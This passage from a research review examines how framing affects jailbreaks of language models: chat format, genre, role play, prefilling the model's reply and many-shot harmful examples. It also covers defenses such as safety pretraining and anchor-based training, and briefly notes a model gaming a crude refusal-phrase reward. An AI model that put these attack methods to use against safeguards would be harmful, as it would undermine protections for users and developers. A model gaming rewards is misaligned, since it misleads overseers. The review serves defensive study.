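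The pseudonymous writer janus popularized a vocabulary for this idea in "Simulators", a 2022 LessWrong essay, calling the model a simulator and the characters in its output simulacra. Later that year, Andreas (2022) made a related argument more cautiously in *Language Models as Agent Models*. Training text contains no direct record of what its writers believed or wanted. Even so, Andreas argued, a model can infer properties of a passage's likely writer, and these inferences can shape what it writes next, much as a writer's intentions would. He surveyed experiments in which models did this for particular intentions, beliefs and goals, but described the models of the time as error-prone.

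*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and colleagues, 2023) applies the simulator idea to chatbots. The simulator consists of the base model, the procedure that picks each token, and the user interface. Shanahan and colleagues think it is inappropriate to attribute beliefs or goals to the chatbot itself, although a character can appear to have them. They conclude that with such a system "it is role-play all the way down". If so, a refusal is part of the character, and text that calls for a different character may remove the refusal.

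However, a genre involves more than a character. An encyclopedia article, for example, has a recognizable style but hardly any visible author. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) therefore uses "simulacrum" to cover writing style, language and ways of handling information as well as persona.

The simulator view can explain almost any output after the fact, whether the model refuses (it was simulating a careful assistant) or insults the user (it was simulating a rude one). Testing the view requires predicting which framings will increase harmful replies, and by how much. The view also does not easily explain Kim and colleagues' finding that meaningless filler can strengthen a jailbreak.

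Another difficulty is that a chat model trained on people's preferences no longer simply continues documents as their authors would. Describing the model as playing a character may still fit its behavior well, but the argument from text prediction doesn't guarantee that it will. The description also doesn't make the harm less real. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between playing a part and taking real action starts to look moot once a chatbot can affect the world, such as by sending email.

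### One transcript in two settings

The gardening help line shows how a setting could change the effect of the same words. Suppose the agent's next reply is an insult 0.1% of the time in a routine call, and 30% of the time in a bad-tempered call, where the agent is losing their temper. Only 1% of real help-desk calls are bad-tempered. Novelists rarely quote routine calls at length, so suppose 40% of the transcripts quoted in novels are bad-tempered.

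| What comes before the next line | Chance that the line is an insult |
|---|---|
| A help-desk transcript | 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 30% ≈ 0.4% |
| A quarrel in a novel | 40% (assumed) |
| A help-desk transcript quoted in that novel | 0.60 × 0.1% + 0.40 × 30% ≈ 12% |

An insult is about 30 times as likely in a help-desk transcript quoted in a novel as in a real one, even when the preceding text is identical. The quoted transcript is evidence about what a help-desk agent would say and about why a novelist would quote the transcript.

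Polite replies in the transcript still help, because each one is about 1.4 times as likely in a routine call as in a bad-tempered one. After five of them, the chance of an insult in the novel falls from 12% to about 3%. About twelve are needed to bring the odds of a bad-tempered call back to their level in an ordinary help-desk transcript, so in this example the attacker's framing, only a few sentences long, cancels the effect of about twelve of the developer's safe examples.

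The calculation may understate the disadvantage to the developer, because it assumes that a bad-tempered agent is equally likely to snap at any point. If novelists tend to save the outburst for the end of the scene, a run of polite replies is weaker evidence that no outburst is coming. A turncoat character poses the same problem in Nardo's essay.

### Format, genre and stated purpose

Researchers often describe an attack as "reframing" when it makes several changes at once. An attacker can remove the chat format, for example by deleting the headings that show who is speaking. They can change the genre, turning a question into a scene in a story or an entry in a manual. Or they can keep the format and genre but change the stated author or purpose, for example by introducing a help-line chat as a comedy writer's work. Each change could affect a base model for a different reason, so a controlled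 test would make one at a time.

The nearest evidence on the chat format comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested Llama 2 base models and found that safety scores fell when the prompt had headings for question and answer. So a chat format on its own mostly gets a base model to answer, and doesn't make its answers safer.

Chat models' training associates refusals with a particular format. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ChatBug*, found that omitting this format weakened refusals, while substituting another chat format sometimes had little effect. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, sent harmful requests from AdvBench to DeepSeek V3.2 without any attack. Through an interface designed for filling in text, 40.58% of the replies were unsafe, compared with 1.73% through a chat interface. On harmful requests from XSTest, the rates were 53.50% and 0%.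 The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the company may treat traffic through the two interfaces differently in other ways, but it suggests that refusals can depend heavily on whether the model receives a request as part of a chat.

There is much less evidence on genre. No published study seems to have given a base model the same harmful request as a letter, a scene and an encyclopedia entry while holding length and wording roughly constant. Tests with toxic sentence openings, like those Askell and colleagues used in 2021, vary how toxic the opening is without controlling the type of document, so they don't fill this gap. A useful experiment would test each genre with and without a safety prompt and count refusals, harmful answers and replies that are neither. Adding safe examples one at a time would then show how many it takes to cancel the effect of each framing.

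Huang and colleagues again provide the closest evidence on the effect of stating a document's author and purpose. Adding URIAL's system text, which introduces an AI assistant, raised the same models' safety scores even without examples. But the text also forbids harmful content, so the improvement may come from the rules rather than from the description of the assistant. Separating the two effects would require keeping the rules and changing only the stated speaker.

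Work on trained models suggests that stated purpose can matter a great deal. Betley and colleagues prevented misaligned behavior by giving a harmless reason for the insecure code, and Liu and colleagues did so by labeling the answers as bad examples. In both cases the stated purpose made the model safer, so these results don't show how well a false purpose works for an attacker.

### JB-Completions

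Most safety benchmarks consist of requests, which suit chat models better than base models. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues therefore rewrote requests from existing benchmarks as text to be continued, and released the result as JB-Completions. For example, a question about how to be rude to a gardener would become the opening of a passage that naturally goes on to explain how.

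Presenting a request as a half-finished passage makes it easier for a base model to show what it can produce. But an apology would be an odd way to continue the passage, so a model that might decline a direct question has less opportunity to refuse.

Maini and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier with slightly modified instructions. Under these instructions, a continuation counts only if it is clearly harmful and reasonably substantial. Vague or very short text doesn't count, nor does text that only discusses harmful behavior. If the request calls for code, the output must contain code.

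Maini and colleagues' ordinary base model, with 1.7 billion parameters and none of their safety measures, had an attack success rate of 44% on JB-Completions. The 38.8% in their abstract comes from a different test, run after they had trained the model for chat and then on math problems. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of only 9.89% on JB-Completions for an ordinary base model of the same size.

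| | Model that scored 44% | Model that scored 9.89% |
|---|---|---|
| Design | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters |
| Training text | FineWeb-Edu, StackOverflow, FineMath and Cosmopedia | FineWeb-Edu only |
| Amount of text | probably about 600 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
| Judge | HarmBench classifier | not stated for this test |

The two models have the same design and size, so the difference might come from their training text. One was trained on FineWeb-Edu, which contains web pages selected for their educational value. The other's training text added programming questions with answers, mathematics, and artificially generated textbooks and articles. Practice in continuing step-by-step explanations could have made the second model better at completing harmful ones.

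The amount of training is another plausible cause. Li, Tang and colleagues write that the safety-trained model from Maini and colleagues' study was trained on six times as many tokens as their own. If the ordinary model in that study was trained on as many, it was probably more capable than theirs. A weaker model would more often write vague or confused continuations, which a strict judge would not count.

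Differences in judging are harder to assess. Elsewhere in their paper, Li, Tang and colleagues report two rates. One counts every reply without a stock refusal phrase, which would give nearly 100% for a base model that rarely refuses, so it can't be the source of the 9.89%. The other comes from GPT-5.4-mini, which was told to count even vague or partial compliance. That more lenient judge should have produced a higher rate than the HarmBench classifier unless most of the continuations were off topic, so it probably doesn't explain the lower score.

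The training text and the number of tokens remain the most likely reasons, but Li, Tang and colleagues don't discuss the gap, and nobody has tested either explanation. An easy first step would be to score both models' outputs with the same judge. If the gap remained, researchers could train one model on each collection for the same number of tokens. Until then, 44% and 9.89% are useful only as baselines within their own studies. A new safety method that scored 15% would look much better than the 44% baseline but worse than the 9.89% one.

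Neither figure measures the effect of framing, because neither study reports how the same base models respond to the original requests in a question-and-answer format. A model might score 44% on completions because that format makes refusal difficult, or because it would comply with many harmful requests in any format. The second explanation is plausible, because the Llama 2 base models that Wang, Chen and colleagues tested often complied when given only a question template.

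### Framing after chat training

Li, Tang and colleagues also gave their ordinary model chat training that included examples of refusals, and the attack success rate on JB-Completions fell to almost zero. Rewriting a request as text to be continued was not enough to get past refusal training, even in a small model.

But when the researchers wrote the first 20 characters of a harmful answer into the model's turn, the model failed to refuse 92% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini judged that it complied 64% of the time.

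Li, Zhen and colleagues tested the importance of position more directly. They placed the same compliance-encouraging text either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, changing only its position relative to the chat format's role markers. Across 32 open models, the text raised the average attack success rate by at most 5.0 percentage points in the user's message. At the start of the reply, it raised the rate by 41.4 points when the models answered directly and 34.6 points when they reasoned first.

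One explanation is that chat training teaches models to distrust what users write but rarely trains them to reject their own words. Another is that text at the start of a reply is closer to what the model writes next. Both may contribute, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

This change of position had little effect on some commercial models. The success rate on AdvBench rose from 1.54% to 75.77% for Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 1.92% to 3.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it stayed at 0.19% for GPT-5.2. The Claude result is more informative than the GPT-5.2 result because Anthropic's interface explicitly allowed users to start the model's reply. Li, Zhen and colleagues used the same layout for GPT-5.2 but did not establish that the service treated the text as the beginning of a reply.

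Role-play prompts keep the chat format but ask the model to answer as a character, often one to whom the usual rules don't apply. Li, Zhen and colleagues compared 56 jailbreak techniques and found role play among the most effective types, along with instructions that override the model's usual behavior and text strings found by automated search. One role-play template succeeded on every request with four models, including Gemma-3-27B, which was among the five safest of the 32 models overall.

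The ranking of techniques is less general than the size of the study suggests, because it rests on eight models chosen to represent seven families, and the newest open models in the study date from December 2025. Many role-play templates also tell the model to ignore its rules or never to refuse, so their success doesn't show what the character contributes. A fair comparison would give the same instructions with and without a character. Still, the results are good evidence that framing continued to affect open models at the end of 2025, despite chat training.

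### Training for the same behavior in every framing

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that a model's safety behavior should depend on what the user is trying to do and stay the same however the request is worded. They write *R*ᶜ for the model's average error with requests in framing *c*. An obvious way to make behavior consistent is to train the model to minimize

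$$\text{average of }R_c+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_c)$$

Here λ sets how heavily the training penalizes differences between framings.

However, a model can also reduce the differences by getting worse on the formats it handles well. Suppose it mishandles 5% of requests in a plain format and 45% in a role-play format. If both rates moved to 25%, the average would be unchanged and the penalty would disappear. With a large enough λ, even a rate of 30% in both formats would count as an improvement.

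Their solution, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), treats the most reliable format as a fixed target. In this format, called the anchor, a program can check the answer, as with a multiple-choice question. The penalty for the other formats is

$$\sum_{c\ne\text{anchor}}\big(R_c-\mathrm{sg}[R_{\text{anchor}}]\big)^2$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes training treat the anchor's error as a constant. In the example, the penalty therefore pushes the 45% down toward 5% without pushing the 5% up.

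Wang, Yao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several replies to the same prompt. They then tested it on several versions of each harmful request, produced with different models and procedures from those used for the training data. GPT-4.1 judged the open-ended replies.

| Model | Prompts handled correctly | Requests handled correctly in every version |
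|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 73.04% | 13.73% |
| GRPO with the variance penalty | 62.25% | 8.82% |
| GRPO with AIR | 88.24% | 60.78% |
| GPT-5.2, for comparison | 85.05% | 26.47% |

The variance penalty made the model worse on both measures, as predicted. AIR improved both, and the share of requests with at least one failure fell from 86% to 39%. If each request has the same number of versions, the published rates imply that, among requests with at least one failure, the model failed on an average of roughly 31% of versions with GRPO alone and 30% with AIR. So on the requests that still had failures, the model's behavior varied with the framing about as much as before.

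The versions were a mix of common jailbreak templates and formats such as multiple choice, so the test didn't isolate the effect of genre. It also combined two different abilities, choosing the safe option in a multiple-choice question and refusing a request.

Wang, Yao and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that AIR teaches the model to recognize the same intent in different wording. The average distance between the model's activations for versions of the same request fell from 86.47 to 71.54. But the distances between unrelated requests may have shrunk too, in which case the model might not be any better at telling one intent from another.

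In a more convincing experiment, the researchers replaced the judge for open-ended replies with a crude rule that gave full marks for stock refusal phrases. With GRPO alone, the model learned to satisfy the rule but scored badly with a proper judge. With AIR, it also satisfied the rule but kept much more of its safe behavior, apparently because the anchors still rewarded real compliance with safety rules.

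Complete consistency would be a mistake, because framing sometimes changes what a user wants. A novelist who asks for an insulting line of dialogue wants something different from a user who wants the help line to insult a customer. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they made the AIR penalty too strong, and they suggest that the penalty may suppress legitimate differences between prompts. Their main tests, on harmful requests, moral dilemmas and math, don't establish whether the trained model still helps the novelist. Testing that would require pairing each harmful request with a harmless one in the same framing.

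The conflict is more basic for a base model, because its task is to predict text. A quarrel in a novel is more likely to contain an insult than a help-desk transcript, and training the model to ignore that difference would make it worse at predicting novels. A developer who relies on a safety prompt can't apply AIR without changing the weights. The closest substitute would be safe examples in several genres, such as a story in which a character declines to insult someone. The twelve polite replies in the earlier calculation were all in one format, and fewer examples might have a greater effect if they were in the attacker's chosen genre.

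## Refusals that base models learn in pretraining, 2024–2026

Researchers can credit a safety prompt with refusals that the model would have produced without it. Measurements since 2024 have shown that many base models refuse some requests without any chat training, though the refusal rate varies widely with the model, the requests and the layout of the prompt. Before then, researchers commonly assumed that only chat training taught models to refuse. Some developers now also deliberately put refusals and warnings into the pretraining text.

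### 100 harmful requests without a safety prompt

In September 2024, interpretability researchers sent 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench collection to three base models and their chat versions. The base models were Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and the first LLaMA (7 billion). On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat versions refused 90%.

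The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Keyword matching is a poor way to measure attacks on base models because it counts rambling replies as successful attacks. It also leaves those replies out of the refusal count, so the 48% figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

The researchers used no safety prompt, but they still had to choose a format for each request. The Qwen base model could handle its chat version's format. Gemma mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense in its own chat format, so they relabeled the speakers. For LLaMA they used the format of Vicuna, its chat version, but removed the system message so that the model couldn't pick up good behavior from it. All three formats labeled the reply "assistant", which is itself evidence about the speaker. One reader of the results remarked that a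 base model would probably expect a speaker labeled "henchman" to have fewer scruples.

A later check on Pythia 12B showed how much the layout matters. This base model refused 13% of harmful requests with only the labels "User" and "Assistant", and 100% when the researchers added Vicuna's system message. The two-sentence message introduces a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant, and describes the assistant's answers as helpful, detailed and polite. It doesn't mention harm or refusing. This fits URIAL's success on Llama-2-70b with a single harmless example.

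Many of Pythia's refusals were incoherent or what the researchers called "incompetent", meaning replies that it didn't understand the request or didn't know how to help. The first LLaMA often gave the same kinds of replies. A keyword rule can't distinguish them from refusals on principle. The obvious control is to send harmless requests with the same system message. If Pythia refused those just as often, its 100% refusal rate would mean that the message had made it unhelpful in general rather than cautious about harmful requests.

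The distinction also matters for attacks, because harmless examples could remove incompetent refusals. Someone who refuses because they don't know the answer is unlikely to have written a text that already contains several expert answers, even harmless ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues' results for Llama 2 are compatible with this, since three ordinary question-and-answer pairs made the base models more compliant with harmful requests than a question template alone. Nobody appears to have tested whether incompetent refusals were the reason.

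Wang, Chen and colleagues wrote that base models rarely reject a request, and Lin and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b a low safety score when it was prompted with only a question template. Both used different models, requests and judges from the 2024 group, so their results don't necessarily contradict the 48%. The layout may also explain some of the disagreement, because a heading for an answer suggests an AI assistant less strongly than the label "assistant" does. Swapping the labels on one model, with everything else fixed, would show how much the layout explains.

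### Whether assistant text in the training data is responsible

The simplest explanation for these refusals is that the models' pretraining data included chatbot transcripts. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and people soon posted many of its replies online. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were both trained on text collected after that, and many of their refusals resemble a chat model's.

Some readers also questioned whether these were base models in the usual sense. Qwen's developers say that the pretraining text for the next version, Qwen2, included text written by earlier Qwen models and "high-quality multi-task instruction data". They have not described Qwen 1.5's pretraining text, but it may have been similar. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to remove unsafe material. One reader suggested that filtering alone could cause refusals, because once the harmful answers are gone,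 a refusal is one of the few likely replies left. The opposing view was that a model trained only to predict text is still a base model, whatever the text contains. By that definition, the experiment is still a valid test of base models, but the term no longer implies that a model was trained only on what people happened to write.

The first LLaMA's refusals are harder to explain by chatbot transcripts. It refused about half of the requests, even though its web text dates from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The reader who had argued hardest for the transcript explanation withdrew the argument after considering this. Pythia is stronger evidence, because its training text, a collection called the Pile, dates from 2020, so its 13% refusal rate can't come from ChatGPT.

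The researchers' best guess was that the older models learned to refuse from ordinary web text, where people often write things like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to." This would explain why the first LLaMA's refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralizing. Ordinary web text may give models a modest tendency to turn down requests, and chatbot text may make their refusals more frequent and more fluent. Comparing older and newer models doesn't prove this, since they also differ in size, training and general ability.

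### Counts from 2026

More recent base models refuse anywhere from a small share of harmful requests to nearly all of them. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (Peng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested three base models and their chat versions with 200 direct requests from the GuidedBench collection. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals on the BeaverTails and HarmBench collections.

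| Base model | Requests | Refusal rate | Chat version's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | GuidedBench | 97.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GuidedBench | 47.5% | 96% |
| Ministral-3-8B | GuidedBench | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | BeaverTails | 48.04% | – |
| Llama-3-8B | HarmBench | 55.35% | – |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | BeaverTails | 35.15% | – |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HarmBench | 61.01% | – |

Yu and colleagues also list a rate of 15.63% for Mistral-7B on BeaverTails, the lowest in their study. The table leaves it out because their appendices identify the model as the instruction-tuned version, not a base model. They explain elsewhere that Mistral's base version didn't reliably follow the instruction format. The BeaverTails rates are less precise than their decimals suggest because that test used only 50 requests.

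Changing the requests was enough to reverse the ranking of Llama and Qwen, so a single refusal rate describes a base model poorly. Refusing is also not quite the same as being harmless. On HarmBench, 55.35% of Llama-3-8B's replies were refusals, and a safety classifier marked 48.43% as harmful. These rates add up to more than 100%, so at least 3.8% of the replies counted as both. The most likely reason is that Yu and colleagues looked for refusals only in the first 150 characters, and some replies declined and then went on to help. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the two rates add up to less than 94%, so at least 6% of its replies were neither refusals nor marked harmful.

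Peng and colleagues suggest that the refusals they found may come from developers filtering pretraining data or including safety examples in it. They didn't test this, and couldn't easily do so without knowing what data each model was trained on.

A recent model can still learn almost all of its refusals in chat training rather than in pretraining. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compares versions of OLMo that its developer, the research institute Ai2, published from successive stages of training. On 60 AdvBench requests, the base version rarely refused, while all four later versions refused nearly every time.

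### Whether chat training strengthens the same mechanism

If chat training only strengthens a tendency that pretraining has already created, a prompt might affect a base model's refusals in much the same way as a chat model's. The 2024 group looked for evidence of this by computing a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Adding a chat model's refusal direction to the activations of its base version produced more refusals. For Qwen and Gemma, further tests suggested that the base and chat versions used the same mechanism. Results for the first LLaMA were less clear, and its base version's refusals didn't seem to depend on a single direction.

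*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that chat training changed the refusal direction, including in Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, and that a direction taken from the base model had only a limited effect in the chat version. This is compatible with the earlier result, which mainly concerned moving directions into base models. A chat model could keep the old mechanism and add another that the base model's direction doesn't affect.

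OLMo-3's base model had very little of the chat model's refusal direction. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured a cosine of 0.155 between the base and chat directions (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated), about twice what chance could readily produce. The cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over the last stretch of pretraining, so more pretraining wasn't bringing the base direction closer to the chat one. OLMo-3's base model also refuses little, so the finding may not apply to a model like Qwen3.5-9B, which refuses nearly everything before chat training.

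### The baseline an experiment needs

To measure what a safety prompt does, an experimenter has to know how the model behaves without it. Otherwise, refusals that come from the weights look like an effect of the prompt. The same goes for measuring how far harmful examples undo the prompt. Suppose the gardening help line runs on a base model that often answers politely anyway. These invented rates show how often it does so under four conditions:

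| | No insulting examples | Three insulting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Headings only | 60% | 20% |
| Headings and safety prompt | 90% | 60% |

The safety prompt works equally well with and without the insulting examples. It raises the odds of a polite reply from 1.5 to 9 without them and from 0.25 to 1.5 with them, a factor of six in both cases. The examples lower the odds by the same factor whether or not the prompt is there. An experimenter who measured only the bottom row would see politeness fall from 90% to 60% and might wrongly conclude that the examples had undone a third of the prompt's effect.

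Lin and colleagues reported a baseline for URIAL, and Llama-2-7b's low score with only a question template suggests that most of its safe behavior under URIAL came from the prompt. But Pythia's jump from 13% to 100% shows that even the baseline must be chosen carefully. A description of a polite assistant may produce most of a safety prompt's effect, so an experiment should include a prompt with neutral headings, one with the label "assistant", and one with the description but no rules or refusals.

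Deleting the safety prompt is also less useful to an attacker than it used to be, at least with some models. Someone who downloads the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and writes the whole prompt still has to get past a model that refused 195 of 200 direct requests. Llama 2 base models often complied without harmful examples, so the examples mainly made their answers more useful. With Qwen3.5-9B, the examples would first have to overcome refusals, as they do in a chat model. Results on Llama 2 base models are therefore a weak guide to how harmful examples would affect Qwen3.5-9B.

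### Rewriting the pretraining text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues tried to produce safe behavior in a base model deliberately. They first scored web text for harm from 0 to 5, using a small classifier and a language model and keeping the higher of the two scores. They then changed the training text in four ways:

- A language model rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 so that it explained the dangers or the history behind sensitive material. The rewritten versions took forms such as podcasts and classroom lectures, and came to about 100 billion tokens.
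- The most harmful text, with scores of 4 and 5, became the basis for conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why.
- A language model turned those conversations into articles with a moral lesson, so that the lesson also appeared outside a chat.
- In harmful passages, the researchers inserted a special marker at random positions, amounting to 5% of the passage's length. While the model writes, an optional procedure can look one token ahead and discard the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker.

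In the refusal conversations, Maini and colleagues often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or with roles such as student and teacher. This is a sensible precaution because the speaker's label seems to matter a lot. If every refusal in the training data comes from an assistant, the model may be less likely to predict one from any other speaker.

On JB-Completions, which presents harmful requests as text to be continued, attacks succeeded 44% of the time against the ordinary base model and 11% of the time against the safety-pretrained one. General ability hardly changed: the average score on nine standard tests was 42.8% after training on unaltered text and 42.9% after training on the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons.

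Maini and colleagues added the changes one at a time to see which helped. They measured these rates after chat training and some further training on math problems, so the rates aren't results for base models.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusal conversations added | 25.1% |
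| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Harm markers added | about 8% |

Removing harmful text made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen such text can't learn how to respond to it. The result counts against the idea that filtering alone makes base models refuse, although a test before chat training would be more direct. The rewritten text lowered the rate by 10.2 percentage points, the refusal conversations by 8.5, and the moral lessons by 5.1, even though the paper describes the moral lessons as bringing the largest gain. The order of the changes may also matter, since a later change has less left to improve.

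A small amount of safety text late in pretraining may be enough to help refusals last through later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two copies of a Pythia-1B checkpoint trained on about 50 billion tokens. One copy was trained on 500 million more tokens of web text and the other on 500 million tokens of safety text, about 1% of the total. Both then went through the same chat training. In its second stage, which trains on preferences between replies, refusals eroded less in the safety-text copy on all three sets of harmful requests. The two copies mistakenly refused harmless requests at almost the same rate, 37.8% and 37.7%, so the difference doesn't come from a general reluctance to answer.

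### Teaching a base model to check what it has written

Li, Tang and colleagues argue in *Beyond Safe Data* that cleaning up the training text isn't enough, because a model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. They built an artificial world of invented drugs and health effects to show this. Patients need to know that a drug can cause a certain illness as a side effect, but the same fact in reverse is a harmful answer to the question of which drug to use to cause that illness.

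After the researchers removed every backward statement about a harmful effect, attacks that wrote the first words of the model's reply still succeeded 30.6% of the time. Removing all mention of harmful effects brought the rate close to zero but also lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.46% to 53.89%. These numbers come from a toy world with a single kind of inference and don't carry over to web text, but the argument applies wherever a harmful answer is a simple rearrangement of useful facts.

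Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, keeps the original text and inserts safety verdicts into it. A program divides each document into segments of up to about 100 words. A small classifier judges each segment as "safe" or "unsafe", and the program inserts the verdict directly after the segment. If the verdict is "unsafe", the program also adds the type of harm and then the token that marks the end of a text. The model thus learns to judge what it has just written and stop if the verdict is "unsafe". Maini and colleagues' randomly placed markers can come before the harmful words they refer to, so they don't teach a model to judge a finished passage.

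Li, Tang and colleagues trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, one with verdicts and one without, and then gave both chat training. Attacks from JB-Completions almost never succeeded on either model, or on Maini and colleagues' safety-pretrained model after its own chat training, so the success rates were too low to distinguish the three. When the researchers used stronger attacks, either writing the start of a harmful reply or using GCG to search for a string, the model trained with verdicts had the lowest attack success rate. These results can't be compared with Maini and colleagues' figures of 44% and 11%, which were measured straight after pretraining, before any chat training.

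The chat training also included verdicts, so it might have produced the benefit by itself. To check, the researchers trained another model with verdicts only in its chat training. It identified 80.35% of unsafe replies, compared with 91.22% for the model whose pretraining also included verdicts, and the same attacks succeeded against it more often.

A low attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean a model refuses. A model that checks its output every 100 words or so can begin a harmful passage and then stop. Many judges would count that as a failed attack if the fragment was too short to be useful, but for some requests 100 words could be enough.

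### Harmful examples in the prompt

Neither study's main experiments put harmful examples before the request, although ICA and many-shot jailbreaking were already well known when both studies appeared. Maini and colleagues tested completions, direct requests, and further training on harmless data. Li, Tang and colleagues tested all three, plus training on harmful data, attack strings found by automated search, and replies that the attacker had begun. Whether harmful examples in the prompt undo the safety behavior of safety-pretrained models therefore remains an open question.

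The two-source model gives a rough estimate of how many harmful examples would cancel the benefit of safety pretraining. A drop in the success rate from 44% to 11% lowers the log-odds of a harmful continuation by 1.85. If each harmful example raised the log-odds by 1, as in the earlier illustrations, two examples would more than cancel the benefit. At about 0.5 per example, which is closer to Vicuna's results between one and ten examples, it would take four. This assumes that safety pretraining changes only the starting point. If it also weakened the effect of each example, canceling the benefit could take many more, and a test with no examples can't distinguish the two cases.

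Safety Reflection Pretraining is harder to predict. Every passage the model read in training had verdicts at regular intervals, so a prompt with ten harmful answers and no verdicts is unlike anything it saw in training. The model might start writing verdicts again as soon as it begins its own reply, or it might follow the pattern in the prompt and leave them out. In the second case, the examples would disable the safeguard without having to outweigh it. Researchers could test this by adding harmful examples a few at a time and recording the attack success rate and how often the model still writes a verdict.

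## Training models to resist harmful examples, 2024–2026

A more direct defense than safety pretraining is to train a chat model to refuse at the end of prompts full of harmful examples. Researchers disagree about whether this training raises the intercept of the power law, so that an attacker needs a longer prompt, or flattens the slope, so that extra examples stop helping. Anil and colleagues found in 2024 that it changed only the intercept, but Ackerman and Panickssery found in 2025 that it flattened the slope.

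### Training that changed only the intercept

Anil and colleagues first tested ordinary safety training by measuring the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful replies at several points during training. They measured insulting and deceptive replies during reinforcement learning, and only insulting replies during supervised learning, in which a model imitates good replies. The intercept rose during training, but each doubling of the number of examples still helped the attacker about as much as before.

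Reinforcement learning can also change how concentrated a model's predictions are, which would alter the NLL of unusual replies, harmful or not. To check this, the researchers recomputed the NLL at a range of temperatures (a setting that spreads out or sharpens the probabilities). The best temperature lowered the intercept by much less than training had raised it.

They then trained the model on the attack itself. In the supervised version, each prompt contained 1 to 10 examples. The example questions, the example answers and the final request could each be harmless or harmful, giving eight combinations, and the model always learned to imitate a good reply. Training used about 1.07 billion tokens, and the tests used up to 30 examples. In the reinforcement learning version, attacks with up to 10 examples replaced the usual prompts for teaching harmlessness, so the model lost reward whenever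 an attack worked.

The intercept rose in both versions, but the slope hardly changed. The floor *K*, which a defender would also like to raise, did not change significantly. Anil and colleagues concluded that none of this training gave lasting protection, but left open whether a different kind of training might.

### Training that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 prompts. Some were attacks containing 8 to 49 harmful answers or 8 to 65 insults, followed by one more request and a safe reply. Half the attacks used the model's official role markers, the special tokens that show who is speaking. The other half put the whole invented conversation inside the user's message, with made-up markers. They also included ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles to preserve the model's other abilities.

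The tests gave the model up to 48 examples from four datasets, two of which came from sources not used in training. The table shows the slope and intercept for attacks with invented markers. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is an average per token, and the published figures imply that the slope is the change in the logarithm of the NLL each time the number of examples doubles.

| Test | Slope before | Slope after | Intercept before | Intercept after |
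|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, training source | −0.022 | −0.013 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Harmful requests, first new source | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Harmful requests, second new source | −0.007 | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Insults, training source | −0.013 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

This is nearly the reverse of the earlier result. The slope flattened on every dataset, but the intercept rose on only two. In three cases, the slope became slightly positive, so more harmful examples made a harmful reply a little less likely.

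A positive slope suggests that the model learned to treat a run of harmful examples as a sign that it should refuse. That would be useful, but an attacker might avoid the refusal by mixing in harmless examples. Ackerman and Panickssery didn't test mixed prompts.

### Why the results differ

| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 2.0 family | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
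| Examples per attack in training | 1–10 | 8–49 or 8–65 |
| Examples per attack in tests | 1–30 (supervised version) | 0–48 |
| Amount of training | up to 1.07 billion tokens | about 4,000 prompts |
| Measure after training | NLL of the whole reply | NLL per token, and judged replies |

The most obvious difference is attack length. Anil and colleagues tested their supervised model on attacks up to three times as long as any in its training data, while Ackerman and Panickssery's longest tests stayed within the lengths they had trained on. Their model may therefore have learned to resist only attacks of familiar lengths, and their experiment doesn't rule out a steeper slope beyond 48 examples.

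However, length can't easily explain the whole disagreement. Anil and colleagues trained on 1 to 10 examples, which covers about two-thirds of the distance from 1 to 30 on a logarithmic scale. If training had flattened the slope at those lengths, much of their line should have been flat before bending, but they report no bend.

The amount of training doesn't explain it either. Ackerman and Panickssery report a maximum prompt length of 8,192 tokens for their model, so their 4,000 prompts totaled at most 33 million tokens, about 3% of what Anil and colleagues used.

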